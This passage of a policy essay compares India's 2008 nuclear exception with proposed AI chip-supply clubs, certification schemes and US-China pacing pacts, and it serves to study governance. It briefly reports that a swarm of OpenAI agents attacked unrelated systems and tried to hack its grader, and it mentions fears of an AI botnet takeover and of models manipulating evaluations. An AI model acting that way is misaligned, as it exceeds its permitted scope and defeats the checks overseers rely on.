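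India first agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones. An AI power would have to list all its data centres above an agreed size, classify each as civilian or military, and set dates for moving any misplaced work. Club members could then sell chips only to the civilian sites. The size limit would determine how many operators were covered. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so that limit would cover thousands of small operators. An exception could instead start with sites big enough to train a frontier model.

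Civilian and military AI would be much harder to keep separate than India's civilian and military nuclear programs. Unlike a reactor, a chip can switch from a hospital's work to an army's in seconds, and an engineer can copy a model from a civilian building to a military one while the original stays in place. Sood recalls that even in the nuclear case, separating personnel was difficult. Imported chips would also free domestic ones for military use. Kimball raised the same objection about uranium in 2008, warning that foreign fuel for India's power stations would leave more of its own uranium for bombs.

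The second undertaking was to open the civilian sites to inspection. In an AI version, inspectors would count the chips at each declared facility, check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, and measure the size of any training run. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. The American Data Center Validated End-User programme is a modest precedent for tying chip sales to conditions at particular sites. It authorises exports to preapproved operators that accept strict compliance measures, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

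The club would also have to stop a government from taking a site off the list after filling it with imported chips. Joseph insisted on permanent safeguards for this sort of reason, and rejected the "voluntary offer" arrangements that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have. Singh told parliament that India would rather close CIRUS and move the French-supplied fuel core of another reactor, Apsara, than admit inspectors to the research centre that housed both. An AI power could similarly move civilian computing out of a military compound. But inspectors could not check a finished computation as they check nuclear material, by weighing it and comparing the result with the accounts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the difficulty of monitoring fast-changing software among the common objections to nuclear models for AI.

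Export controls are the easiest part to apply to AI, at least for hardware. The outside power would pass laws to control the same chips and chipmaking equipment as the club, license their sale and refuse customers the club had refused. India had taken many similar steps by 2008, and its 2005 law covered intangible transfers and brokering. The comparison is weaker where a foreign customer rents computing power over the internet, since no chip crosses a border. It is weaker still if the outside power is China, because China would be enforcing a control list that its rivals had written, much of it to keep technology from China.

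India also promised not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. The AI equivalent would be a promise not to pass on the weights of models with specified dangerous capabilities, or the know-how to train them. Both sides would need to agree on tests for those capabilities, whereas nuclear negotiators had a long-standing list of sensitive plants. The Indian government ran its own enrichment plants, but private companies train most frontier models, and some publish the weights. A government making this promise would have to forbid companies to publish the weights of models above some level of danger. Even club members might disagree about such a ban, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect.

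The AI counterpart of India's fifth undertaking, its moratorium on nuclear tests, would be a moratorium on a specified kind of training. The simplest version is a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Their ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Club members that train much larger models could hardly ask an outsider to accept that limit, so it would have to be higher or apply to everyone. The moratorium could instead cover a specific method, such as letting a model direct the training of its successor without human approval.

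Seismic stations around the world can detect a nuclear explosion, but a training run in a military data centre might be detectable only from its heavy electricity use. A limit on the number of operations used in training also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations can produce a more capable model. India had already tested nuclear weapons when it promised to stop testing, whereas an AI power would be giving up models it had not yet built.

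Finally, India said that it would work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. An AI power could similarly promise to support talks on a general limit on training or computing capacity. Such a promise would restrict it little at first. The treaty that Mukherjee endorsed in September 2008 was to be "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable", so India could go on producing until everyone else agreed to stop. AI diplomacy has not reached even this stage. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China would sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. Washington has also prepared a letter warning dozens of countries that they will lose their place in its AI coalition if they join China's, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.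 A club that demanded exclusive loyalty would make talks on a wider limit harder to start.

### Clauses the 2008 text left out

Less than three weeks before the NSG's decision, Squassoni set out four conditions that the group could attach to an exception for India: an end to supply if India tested a nuclear weapon, a ban on enrichment and reprocessing transfers, a link between supply and India's other commitments, and a declaration that India had stopped producing fissile material for weapons. She called the first three "a bare minimum" and thought it wiser to delay than to go ahead without them. The members adopted only a weak version of the link between supply and India's other commitments. An AI club could set stricter conditions from the start, but the outside power would have reasons to refuse each one.

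With automatic suspension, certain events, such as a refused inspection or an undeclared training run above the limit, would stop all sales at once. This would reverse the effect of the consensus rule, which let a single member friendly to India block a joint cutoff. If sales stopped automatically and members needed consensus to restart them, a single critic could keep them stopped.

India resisted automatic suspension partly on principle. Mukherjee told the Indian Parliament that India had "the sovereign right to test" and would use it if the national interest required. India also had a practical reason. Srivastava explained that if China, Pakistan or even the United States resumed testing, India might need to check weapon designs that it had tested only in 1998. An AI power would have a similar worry about a rival's sudden advance. It would also fear false accusations, because evidence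 of a forbidden training run would probably be more ambiguous than the tremor from a nuclear test. The club could meet part of this objection by suspending only new shipments at first and giving a technical panel a few weeks to establish the facts.

The outsider might also prepare for suspension by stockpiling. Singh wanted the strategic fuel reserve because the United States had cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station after the 1974 test. The Arms Control Association reported that critics feared a large reserve would let India test without serious penalties, and that Congress supported only enough fuel for "reasonable reactor operating requirements". A club could likewise limit chip deliveries to what the declared facilities could use.

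A review date would make the exception lapse after, for example, three years unless the members renewed it. The 2008 decision has no expiry date, and New Delhi opposed even the periodic reviews that some governments wanted, according to the Indian news site Rediff. India was accepting permanent inspections and expected permanent supplies in return. A data centre, like a reactor, is a large investment, and lenders will hesitate if its supply of chips depends on a foreign vote. Each renewal would also reopen the domestic debate, and Singh barely survived one confidence vote over the deal. The club's members may object as well. Sood writes that Washington did not want the NSG monitoring its bilateral agreement with India. The outsider might accept a review more easily if its own obligations lapsed on the same day, or if the exception continued unless a large majority voted to end it.

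The third possible clause would tighten the obligations over time. AI needs this more than nuclear power did, because a limit that makes sense in 2026 may be useless two years later. The draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has such a mechanism. Under its Article VIII, a technical secretariat could change the definition of restricted research as conditions changed.

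To an outside power, this would look like agreeing in advance to unknown terms. Singh promised parliament that he would accept nothing in the safeguards agreement beyond what he had settled with Washington. India's fear of changing rules turned out to be reasonable. In 2011 the NSG revised its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing exports, and Indian media and opposition parties called this a reversal of the exception, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*.

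But India did accept obligations that grew on a fixed schedule. Its separation plan brought reactors under safeguards in phases up to 2014. An AI club could likewise write the later steps into the original bargain, allowing the outsider more chips as each group of its data centres opened to inspection. For limits that nobody can set in advance, the club could promise that any new restriction on the outsider would apply to the founders on the same date. Joseph's approach, by contrast, left the harder requests until India already had its exception.

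## The case for one standard for every entrant

A club that gives one state private terms has to explain to every later applicant why it can't have them too. Criteria-based accession avoids this problem because every applicant faces the same published conditions. Nuclear experts proposed it after 2008 to repair some of the damage they thought the India exception had done, and several writers have since proposed versions for AI.

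### Fourteen conditions for states outside the NPT

By 2011 the United States wanted India to become a full member of the NSG. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, responded in the Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) by proposing fourteen conditions for any applicant outside the NPT. He objected that the exception had treated India better than the states that had renounced nuclear weapons, because Washington had given India fuel assurances that those states had never received. He thought India should have accepted at least the duties of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and received less help than the non-nuclear states. For example, it could have received safe modern reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing technology.

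Some conditions are routine, such as export laws with penalties and membership of the convention on nuclear terrorism. The demanding ones concern weapons and inspections. An applicant would have to follow three provisions of the NPT without joining it: the ban on helping others get nuclear weapons, the requirement for safeguards on nuclear exports, and the duty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It would also have to ratify an Additional Protocol and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and make every new nuclear facility outside its existing military sites eligible for safeguards.

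India would have lost its sole right to decide which new reactors were civilian. Goldschmidt admitted that this went beyond anything India had agreed to, but pointed out that India could still expand inside its existing military sites. India would also have had to refuse nuclear exports to any non-nuclear state without full-scope safeguards, denying others the treatment it had received itself. However, it could have kept making material for bombs. Goldschmidt asked only for a commitment to start negotiating a fissile material treaty, with the aim of finishing within five years. That was less than Squassoni had wanted in 2008.

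Pakistan would have faced the same conditions. It had been holding up the fissile material negotiations in Geneva since 2009, so it would have had to reverse its policy there. A black-market network had supplied nuclear technology from Pakistan until 2003, but that record would have mattered less because Goldschmidt's conditions deal mostly with an applicant's present laws and promises.

Israel had signed the test ban treaty and needed only to ratify it. But it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and it could hardly promise to negotiate on disarmament without drawing attention to them.

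Goldschmidt conceded that the NSG's existing members might not meet all fourteen conditions. He thought it fair to ask more of newcomers because they would be joining without full-scope safeguards. He softened the double standard on the test ban by letting an applicant's ratification take effect only when the United States and China, which had not ratified the treaty either, did so.

### Benchmarks in place of a bargain

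Hibbs (2016), in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, also wanted a general policy but left the members to set the conditions. One government had estimated that 110 countries could supply the dual-use goods on the NSG's list, and more than half of them were outside the group. Hibbs therefore saw India as the first of many cases.

Since 1997 the NSG had weighed five factors when a state applied, including membership of the NPT or a similar treaty, but had not strictly required any of them. Hibbs warned that if the members chose new factors to fit India, they would in effect make a second exception. A decision about India alone would encourage governments to argue for or against it on grounds that had nothing to do with nuclear exports. It would also let a powerful candidate put pressure on members one at a time.

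He suggested that the members first agree on what NPT membership contributes to the group. They could then ask an applicant that fell short on some factor for a specific commitment to make up for it. If they could not agree on a substitute for a factor they considered essential, the applicant would stay out.

Hibbs raised the possibility of India making a legally binding promise to follow the three NPT provisions Goldschmidt had listed. He thought members should also look at whether India had carried out its 2008 commitments, and noted that its Additional Protocol was "extremely limited in scope". Another possible benchmark was a ban on candidates testing or deploying new nuclear weapons. This would have restricted India and Pakistan more than anything on Goldschmidt's list, because both were enlarging their arsenals.

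Hibbs also worried that India, once inside, would use its veto to keep Pakistan out. He suggested that members could deal with this by setting rigorous benchmarks for Pakistan. Israel might not need to join. It had told the NSG that it was following the guidelines as a non-member, and Hibbs asked why India and Pakistan could not do the same.

Even a state that met every benchmark could not have been sure of entry, because the NSG admits members by consensus. Hibbs wrote that no member had ever blocked a candidate for reasons of national interest, though India's application soon ran into opposition and stalled. If an AI club wants outsiders to trust its criteria, its founders will have to give up the right to refuse a state that meets them.

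### Chips for certified regulation

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, applied the idea to chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had found that it regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. The state's companies would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect the model's weights from theft, report on their largest data centres and share the results of safety tests. Belfield expects these duties to grow over time; notification, for example, could become a requirement for approval.

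The idea of certifying whole jurisdictions dates back to at least August 2023, when Robert Trager and eleven co-authors published *International governance of civilian AI: A jurisdictional certification approach*, a report cited in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Such certification makes a government answerable for all the companies on its territory. The report dealt with civilian AI and left military work aside, much as India's separation plan did.

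Belfield chose chips as the incentive because states cannot usefully stockpile them. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state that loses access soon falls behind. Chip supply is also easier to control than nuclear supply. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. The restrictions would also affect few buyers, since they would cover about one in 400,000 chips.

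The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. They add a chain of custody and random audits, so that the last recorded holder of a missing chip has to answer for it.
3. They require features on the chip itself, which might reveal its location or stop it working without renewed permission.
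4. They withhold chips from states that the agency has not certified.

This would affect outsiders differently depending on which chips they can already buy. Belfield expects that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but had no effective rules for frontier AI when he wrote in 2024, might resent a new condition. He argues that China would gain something, because certification would give it a way to earn access, which the American export controls of that time did not.

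But this offer to China is weaker than it looks. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because the US and China are hostile to each other, China objects to export controls, and the West fears espionage. China would then have to seek a certificate from a body that had excluded it, and open its data centres to that body's auditors.

### What outsiders face under the MIRI draft

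The harshest terms for non-members are in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Members of the agreement could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members would be refused by default.

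Even a member would need the consent of the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build up its factories and then leave. A withdrawing state would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

The draft's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites applies first of all to the members. Training on 16 chips would take about a week to reach the threshold for needing approval, and two years to reach the threshold at which the draft bans it. An owner could not avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster among several buildings, because chips count as one cluster if fast connections link them or they work on the same task.

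The draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even by non-members, which have not agreed to its terms. Members could respond anywhere in the world. They would normally begin with sanctions and could, as a last resort, go on to sabotage or military strikes on data centres. So a state that stayed out would lose access to chips and still have to keep to the training limits or risk attack.

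Scher and colleagues would let non-members use advanced chips only by renting time on them in a member's monitored data centre. They add that members could ban this too.

### A coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a plan with political conditions. It proposed a coalition of democracies that would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries. Members would also help defend one another, share intelligence gathered with AI and coordinate policies such as drug approval. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards".

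Those standards include the safety rules that Amodei recommends for the United States. Independent testers would examine large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would have to protect their weights and promptly report serious incidents.

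Members would also have to reject the use of AI for repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Amodei's proposals for the United States include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the purchase of commercial data for mass surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

Amodei doesn't name a body that would judge whether a candidate had met the standards, and he says each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. He also doesn't explain how members could rely on the benefits. On 12 June, the day after he published the essay, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government that had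 changed its laws to join the coalition would want some protection against decisions like that.

| Entry condition | Amodei's coalition | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Independent tests for four dangers; power to block a model | Certified national regulation, with risk assessments and safety tests | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval above 10²²; limits on research |
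| Chip tracking | Joint export controls, but no register of members' own chips | Registry, chain of custody, audits and later on-chip features | Register of all clusters above the 16-chip limit, updated every 90 days; approval for transfers |
| Security | Strong protection of weights, with regular attempts to break in | Physical, personnel and computer security that becomes stricter as models improve | Inspectors may not remove data from training sites |
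| Political values | Rejection of AI-powered repression; safeguards for civil liberties | None stated | None stated, but members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum |

### A safe state that fails the political test

A government might test every large model, guard the weights, register its chips and report accidents, but also use AI to read private messages and identify dissidents. It could qualify for chips under the Secure Chips Agreement, and it could join under the MIRI draft if it stopped large training runs and protected whistleblowers. Amodei's coalition would have to turn it away, although its laboratories were as safe as any member's. Without chips as a reward, the government would have less reason to keep paying for the tests.

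Amodei would not accept that a surveillance state's laboratories were all that mattered. He thinks AI could make repression permanent, which would make such a state one of the dangers the coalition exists to prevent. Chips the coalition sold it for medical research could also run its surveillance. These are serious reasons for a political condition for entry, but the condition makes the safety rules harder to spread. A ruler risks little by ordering tests of AI models, but limits on surveillance may threaten his hold on power.

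The nuclear suppliers took a different view. According to Hibbs, a candidate's form of government and alliances "surely do not qualify as yardsticks". The Soviet Union helped to found the NSG although it was an adversary of all the other members, and nobody has seriously contested Russia's place since. Democracy was also a poor guide to how carefully a state controlled its exports. In the 1980s, some Western European democracies resisted the full-scope safeguards rule and protected companies that had exported sensitive goods without proper assurances about their use.

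Political conditions also affect whether talks begin. Writing about Amodei's September plan for slowing AI down, a policy adviser called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, reader's letter, The Straits Times, 2026).

A coalition could separate the two kinds of condition by selling chips to any state that met the safety rules and reserving intelligence sharing and mutual defence for democracies. This would not satisfy someone who mainly fears what a repressive government would do with the chips.

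The MIRI draft is a technical agreement, but it also contains political demands. Member states would have to let their citizens report violations to an international body, which many governments would call espionage. They would also have to cancel any contract that forbade such reports and protect the informants' families.

### Standards that suit their authors

A rule can be the same for everyone and still favour those who wrote it. The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states by a cutoff date rather than by name, but that date gave the status to the five countries that had already tested and denied it to India.

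A limit on training could have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Under their draft, people could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on that scale without a special exemption. The countries that moved first would keep their advantage, though it would be smaller than that of the first nuclear powers because anyone can download many of these models.

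A different problem with Amodei's standards is that the United States, the main founder, doesn't meet them. He was urging it to require independent tests and to close the loophole that lets its agencies buy bulk data. If the United States demanded these things of others before doing them itself, the coalition would have a higher standard for entrants than for founders.

Chinese critics also question his motives. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a response to the September plan, attributed his proposals to commercial interests and concerns about competition. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors could not get chips. That does not settle whether the proposals are sound, but an outside power will be suspicious of entry conditions that come from a company it competes with.

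New members will also want to know who can change the rules after they join. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China form the first executive council, and amendments take effect when its members agree. Other states can only submit recommendations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 16-chip limit but gives each member a vote in a general conference. Its council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and would decide most matters by majority vote. Newcomers would have a fairer say under this draft, but the United States and China would each have to accept that the other members could outvote it.

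Founders could answer much of this criticism by first passing their own test, under the same inspectors. If they are not ready, they could follow Goldschmidt's treatment of the test ban and have an entrant's duty begin on the day the founders accept the same duty.

### An outsider that can afford to refuse

A single standard will keep out some states that would have joined under an exception negotiated to suit them. Goldschmidt's conditions had this weakness because India had little reason to meet them. By 2011 it had been free to buy reactors and fuel for almost three years, and membership would have added little more than a say in the rules. An AI club that wants to use chips as an incentive needs to settle its conditions before it sells the chips.

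China can already produce some of the benefits for itself. In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published its weights. The model ranked above most models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChinaTechNews in *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). A country with models like this has little need for access to American ones, although Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting capabilities from its models.

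Chips are a better incentive. Belfield judged in 2024 that other countries were years or even decades from replacing the advanced supply chain, and MIRI, in a later post about states that stay outside its agreement, described China's progress as slow. There is much dispute about how long denying it chips would hold back a country as capable as China. MIRI's confidence depends on China being a member. It argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged, no other country could produce the best AI hardware.

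Who would face the draft's threat of force also depends on whether China joins. If the United States and China enforced the limits together, the threat would be directed at weaker states. If China stayed out, members would be considering attacks on data centres in a country with nuclear weapons under the same provisions.

A large holdout would put pressure on the members as well. MIRI points out that they would have to pay for monitoring it, which would burden small countries most, and that some of their researchers might move there. MIRI would have members ban imports of AI services from non-members, to protect their companies from competitors that skip safety work. Such bans might hurt even a state that makes its own chips, if its companies want foreign customers. But they cannot stop people from downloading a model whose weights are already public.

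If an outside power refused to join, the club could still encourage it to follow some of the rules, as Israel follows the NSG's guidelines without being a member. China, for example, could run the club's safety tests and publish the results without admitting foreign inspectors or promising political reform. The club would learn something about Chinese models and would not owe China any chips in return. It would, however, have to take the results on trust.

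## The case for including rival powers from the start

A coalition of democracies could refuse to sell chips to China, but China could still train a dangerous model. People who want rival powers included from the start therefore conclude that a safety regime without both the United States and China isn't worth founding. They want the two countries to agree first on a narrow core of rules, which other states could then adopt. Each country sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

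### Dangers that cross the club's borders

The Toda Peace Institute, a research institute in Tokyo, raised this kind of objection to Amodei's June proposal for a coalition of democracies. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, pointed out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people whatever alliances their governments belonged to, and that an AI system that escaped human control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan also argued that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, some of which are in countries that the members distrust, and that a state is unlikely to regard rules as legitimate if it had no part in writing them.

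Ryan takes the NPT and the IAEA's safeguards as a model because they "were designed for rivals as well as friends". The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the NPT together. But China and France stayed out until 1992, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect, so a regime can be worth founding without every major power. It is harder to imagine the NPT without one of the two superpowers, and the United States and China hold a similar position in AI.

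Ryan would go well beyond a deal between two countries. He wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verification before the next big jump in AI capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would help set the standards, and a body broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems. This could take a long time. Ryan recalls that negotiators spent a decade on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing verification early.

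The Chinese government also objects to closed groups, as it did after the San Francisco Declaration, although the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, does not include the United States. Some Chinese commentators are suspicious even of talks in which China takes part. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Commentators cited by Asia Times expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks. To satisfy Beijing, a regime would therefore have to include China and also adopt rules that restrain the United States.

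### A pact on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed what a narrow core might contain. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts with the risk of holding back alone. If American laboratories slow down while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the United States may lose its lead. China has the same problem if it restrains its developers and suspects the Americans of carrying on in secret. Each country needs some confidence that the other is holding back too, but they do not trust each other.

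Wagman does not expect them to agree soon on privacy, surveillance, censorship or military AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their own successors, evade oversight or enable a biological or cyber catastrophe. She would limit the pact to these dangers and have negotiators agree in advance on warning signs, such as:

- rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI systems do on their own;
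- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations;
- a sharp move towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- an unusual rise in computing use that suggests aggressive scaling;
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, the developers would have to slow or pause specified work before they reached it. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Neither country would have to do much until the signs appeared, which should make the arrangement easier to agree to.

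The pact would need to define its warning signs precisely. It might, for example, count it as a warning sign if AI systems carried out more than half of a laboratory's research without human review, and then bar the laboratory from training a successor to those systems until outside evaluators had reported. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as research, what counts as review and how to measure the AI systems' share of the work. They would also need access to the laboratory's records, because an outsider could probably detect only the rise in computing use.

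Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants the chance of detection and the losses that follow to be high enough that keeping the pact is a better choice than cheating. In simple terms, a government will comply if *p* × *k* is greater than *g*, where *p* is its chance of getting caught, *k* is what it loses if caught and *g* is what it gains by cheating. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, the loss has to be more than four times the gain.

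It is hard to see what penalty would be large enough to deter the United States or China from cheating. Neither country can fine the other. If American officials caught a Chinese laboratory cheating, they could let American laboratories resume the forbidden work, but that would not deter a government that expected to be far ahead by then. The pact would need to detect cheating very early or carry some other penalty.

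### How the Financial Action Task Force punishes failure

Wagman draws on her experience at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where she chaired the risk group. The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has no founding treaty and cannot pass laws. Its members agree on standards called the 40 Recommendations, and each government writes them into its own law. The standards require governments to make money laundering a crime, for instance, and banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

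Every few years, experts from other countries review each member of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). They compare its laws with the FATF's standards and visit the country to judge whether the laws work in practice. If they find serious failings, the FATF can put the country on one of two public lists. A country on the "grey list" commits to an action plan and reports on its progress. For the worst cases on the "black list", such as North Korea, the FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures, which can include restricting dealings with the country's banks.

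Private companies impose much of the penalty. Banks in other countries examine payments to and from a listed country more closely, charge more for them or refuse to handle them. The country can get off the list by fixing the faults.

In an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) credited this system with changing behaviour "at scale" without decades of treaty ratification. More than 120 countries have adopted the cryptocurrency rules she helped shape. She considers finance a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because governments ran nuclear programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

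In the AI version, governments would agree on broad norms and turn them into criteria about real-world outcomes, because detailed technical rules would be outdated within months. Panels of independent experts from government and industry would assess both companies and states. Those that met the criteria would get market access and cooperation, and the rest would face rising costs. Wagman called an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, and suggested the G20 as the wider coalition.

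The FATF's results are mixed. A commentator in the trade publication AML Intelligence called it the most influential international body that most people have never heard of, but admitted that action against money laundering "remains largely ineffective". Coda Story quoted a complaint that most dirty money passes through the largest and richest countries while small, poor ones get the blame in risk rankings. In 2016, FATF reviewers faulted the United States for letting people own companies anonymously, but the FATF did not list it. This matters for an AI pact because the two countries it would most need to discipline would also be the hardest for others to punish.

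The FATF also began without rival powers, as a group of mostly Western countries. It blacklisted Russia in 2000 and admitted it three years later. China joined in 2007, eighteen years after the founding. This history supports admitting rivals once they meet set criteria at least as well as it supports writing the rules with them.

### Companies first, China last

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They believed their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

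Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

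His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
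3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not come in strict order. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation along similar lines.

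Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, so they, like Wagman's pact, have a model in finance. Wagman replied that such evaluators could provide part of the technical machinery but "solve the problem inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". She called the global step by far the hardest and suspected that the other two steps might not work without it. If she is right, American companies that slowed down together would face growing pressure to speed up again as Chinese models caught up.

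They also differ over what China would get. In November Amodei described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he had written in September that the United States could keep its lead while pacing. This may reassure American politicians, but in Beijing it would sound much like the containment that Yuyuan Tantian warned about. Under Wagman's scheme a state could earn market access by complying. Amodei would offer China only American restraint in return for its own, and no more chips. That might be enough for Chinese leaders who feared losing control of AI as much as he does.

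But Amodei's plan can begin without any foreign government's consent. If evaluators spend a year inside American laboratories, negotiators will know much more about what evaluators can find out and how much access a company can tolerate.

### Using the dialogue to prepare verification

IFP found the employees' letter vague and tried to turn its request into policy. Under its conditional version of pacing, governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. This resembles Wagman's warning signs, though IFP stresses that AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

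One of IFP's 23 recommendations is that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Another is that countries with national AI institutes work together on the same problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would lead a consortium with industry to supply the technology. The consortium would set up hardware testbeds and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' computing without those countries' help.

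Neither government would have to accept a limit before it had some way to check the other's compliance, and the United States would keep the verification tools even if the talks failed. However, IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Washington would then be asking Chinese officials to help design inspections while trying to hold back their industry.

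Thorbecke would keep safety talks entirely separate from the economic contest. She would consider them successful if each side could see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears. "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips," she wrote. Her argument also applies to an Indian-style exception, which would trade computer chips for safety commitments.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down in 2026

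Official AI talks between the United States and China stopped after 2024, the year the two countries declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart the dialogue, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). There is no sign that they adopted an AI protocol. American officials wanted a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, and hoped for at least one round of talks on AI alone before Xi visited Washington in September.

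Even outside observers had modest expectations. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides would try to settle basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". After many delays, AI became one item in trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, though Thorbecke had advised against mixing the issues in this way. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

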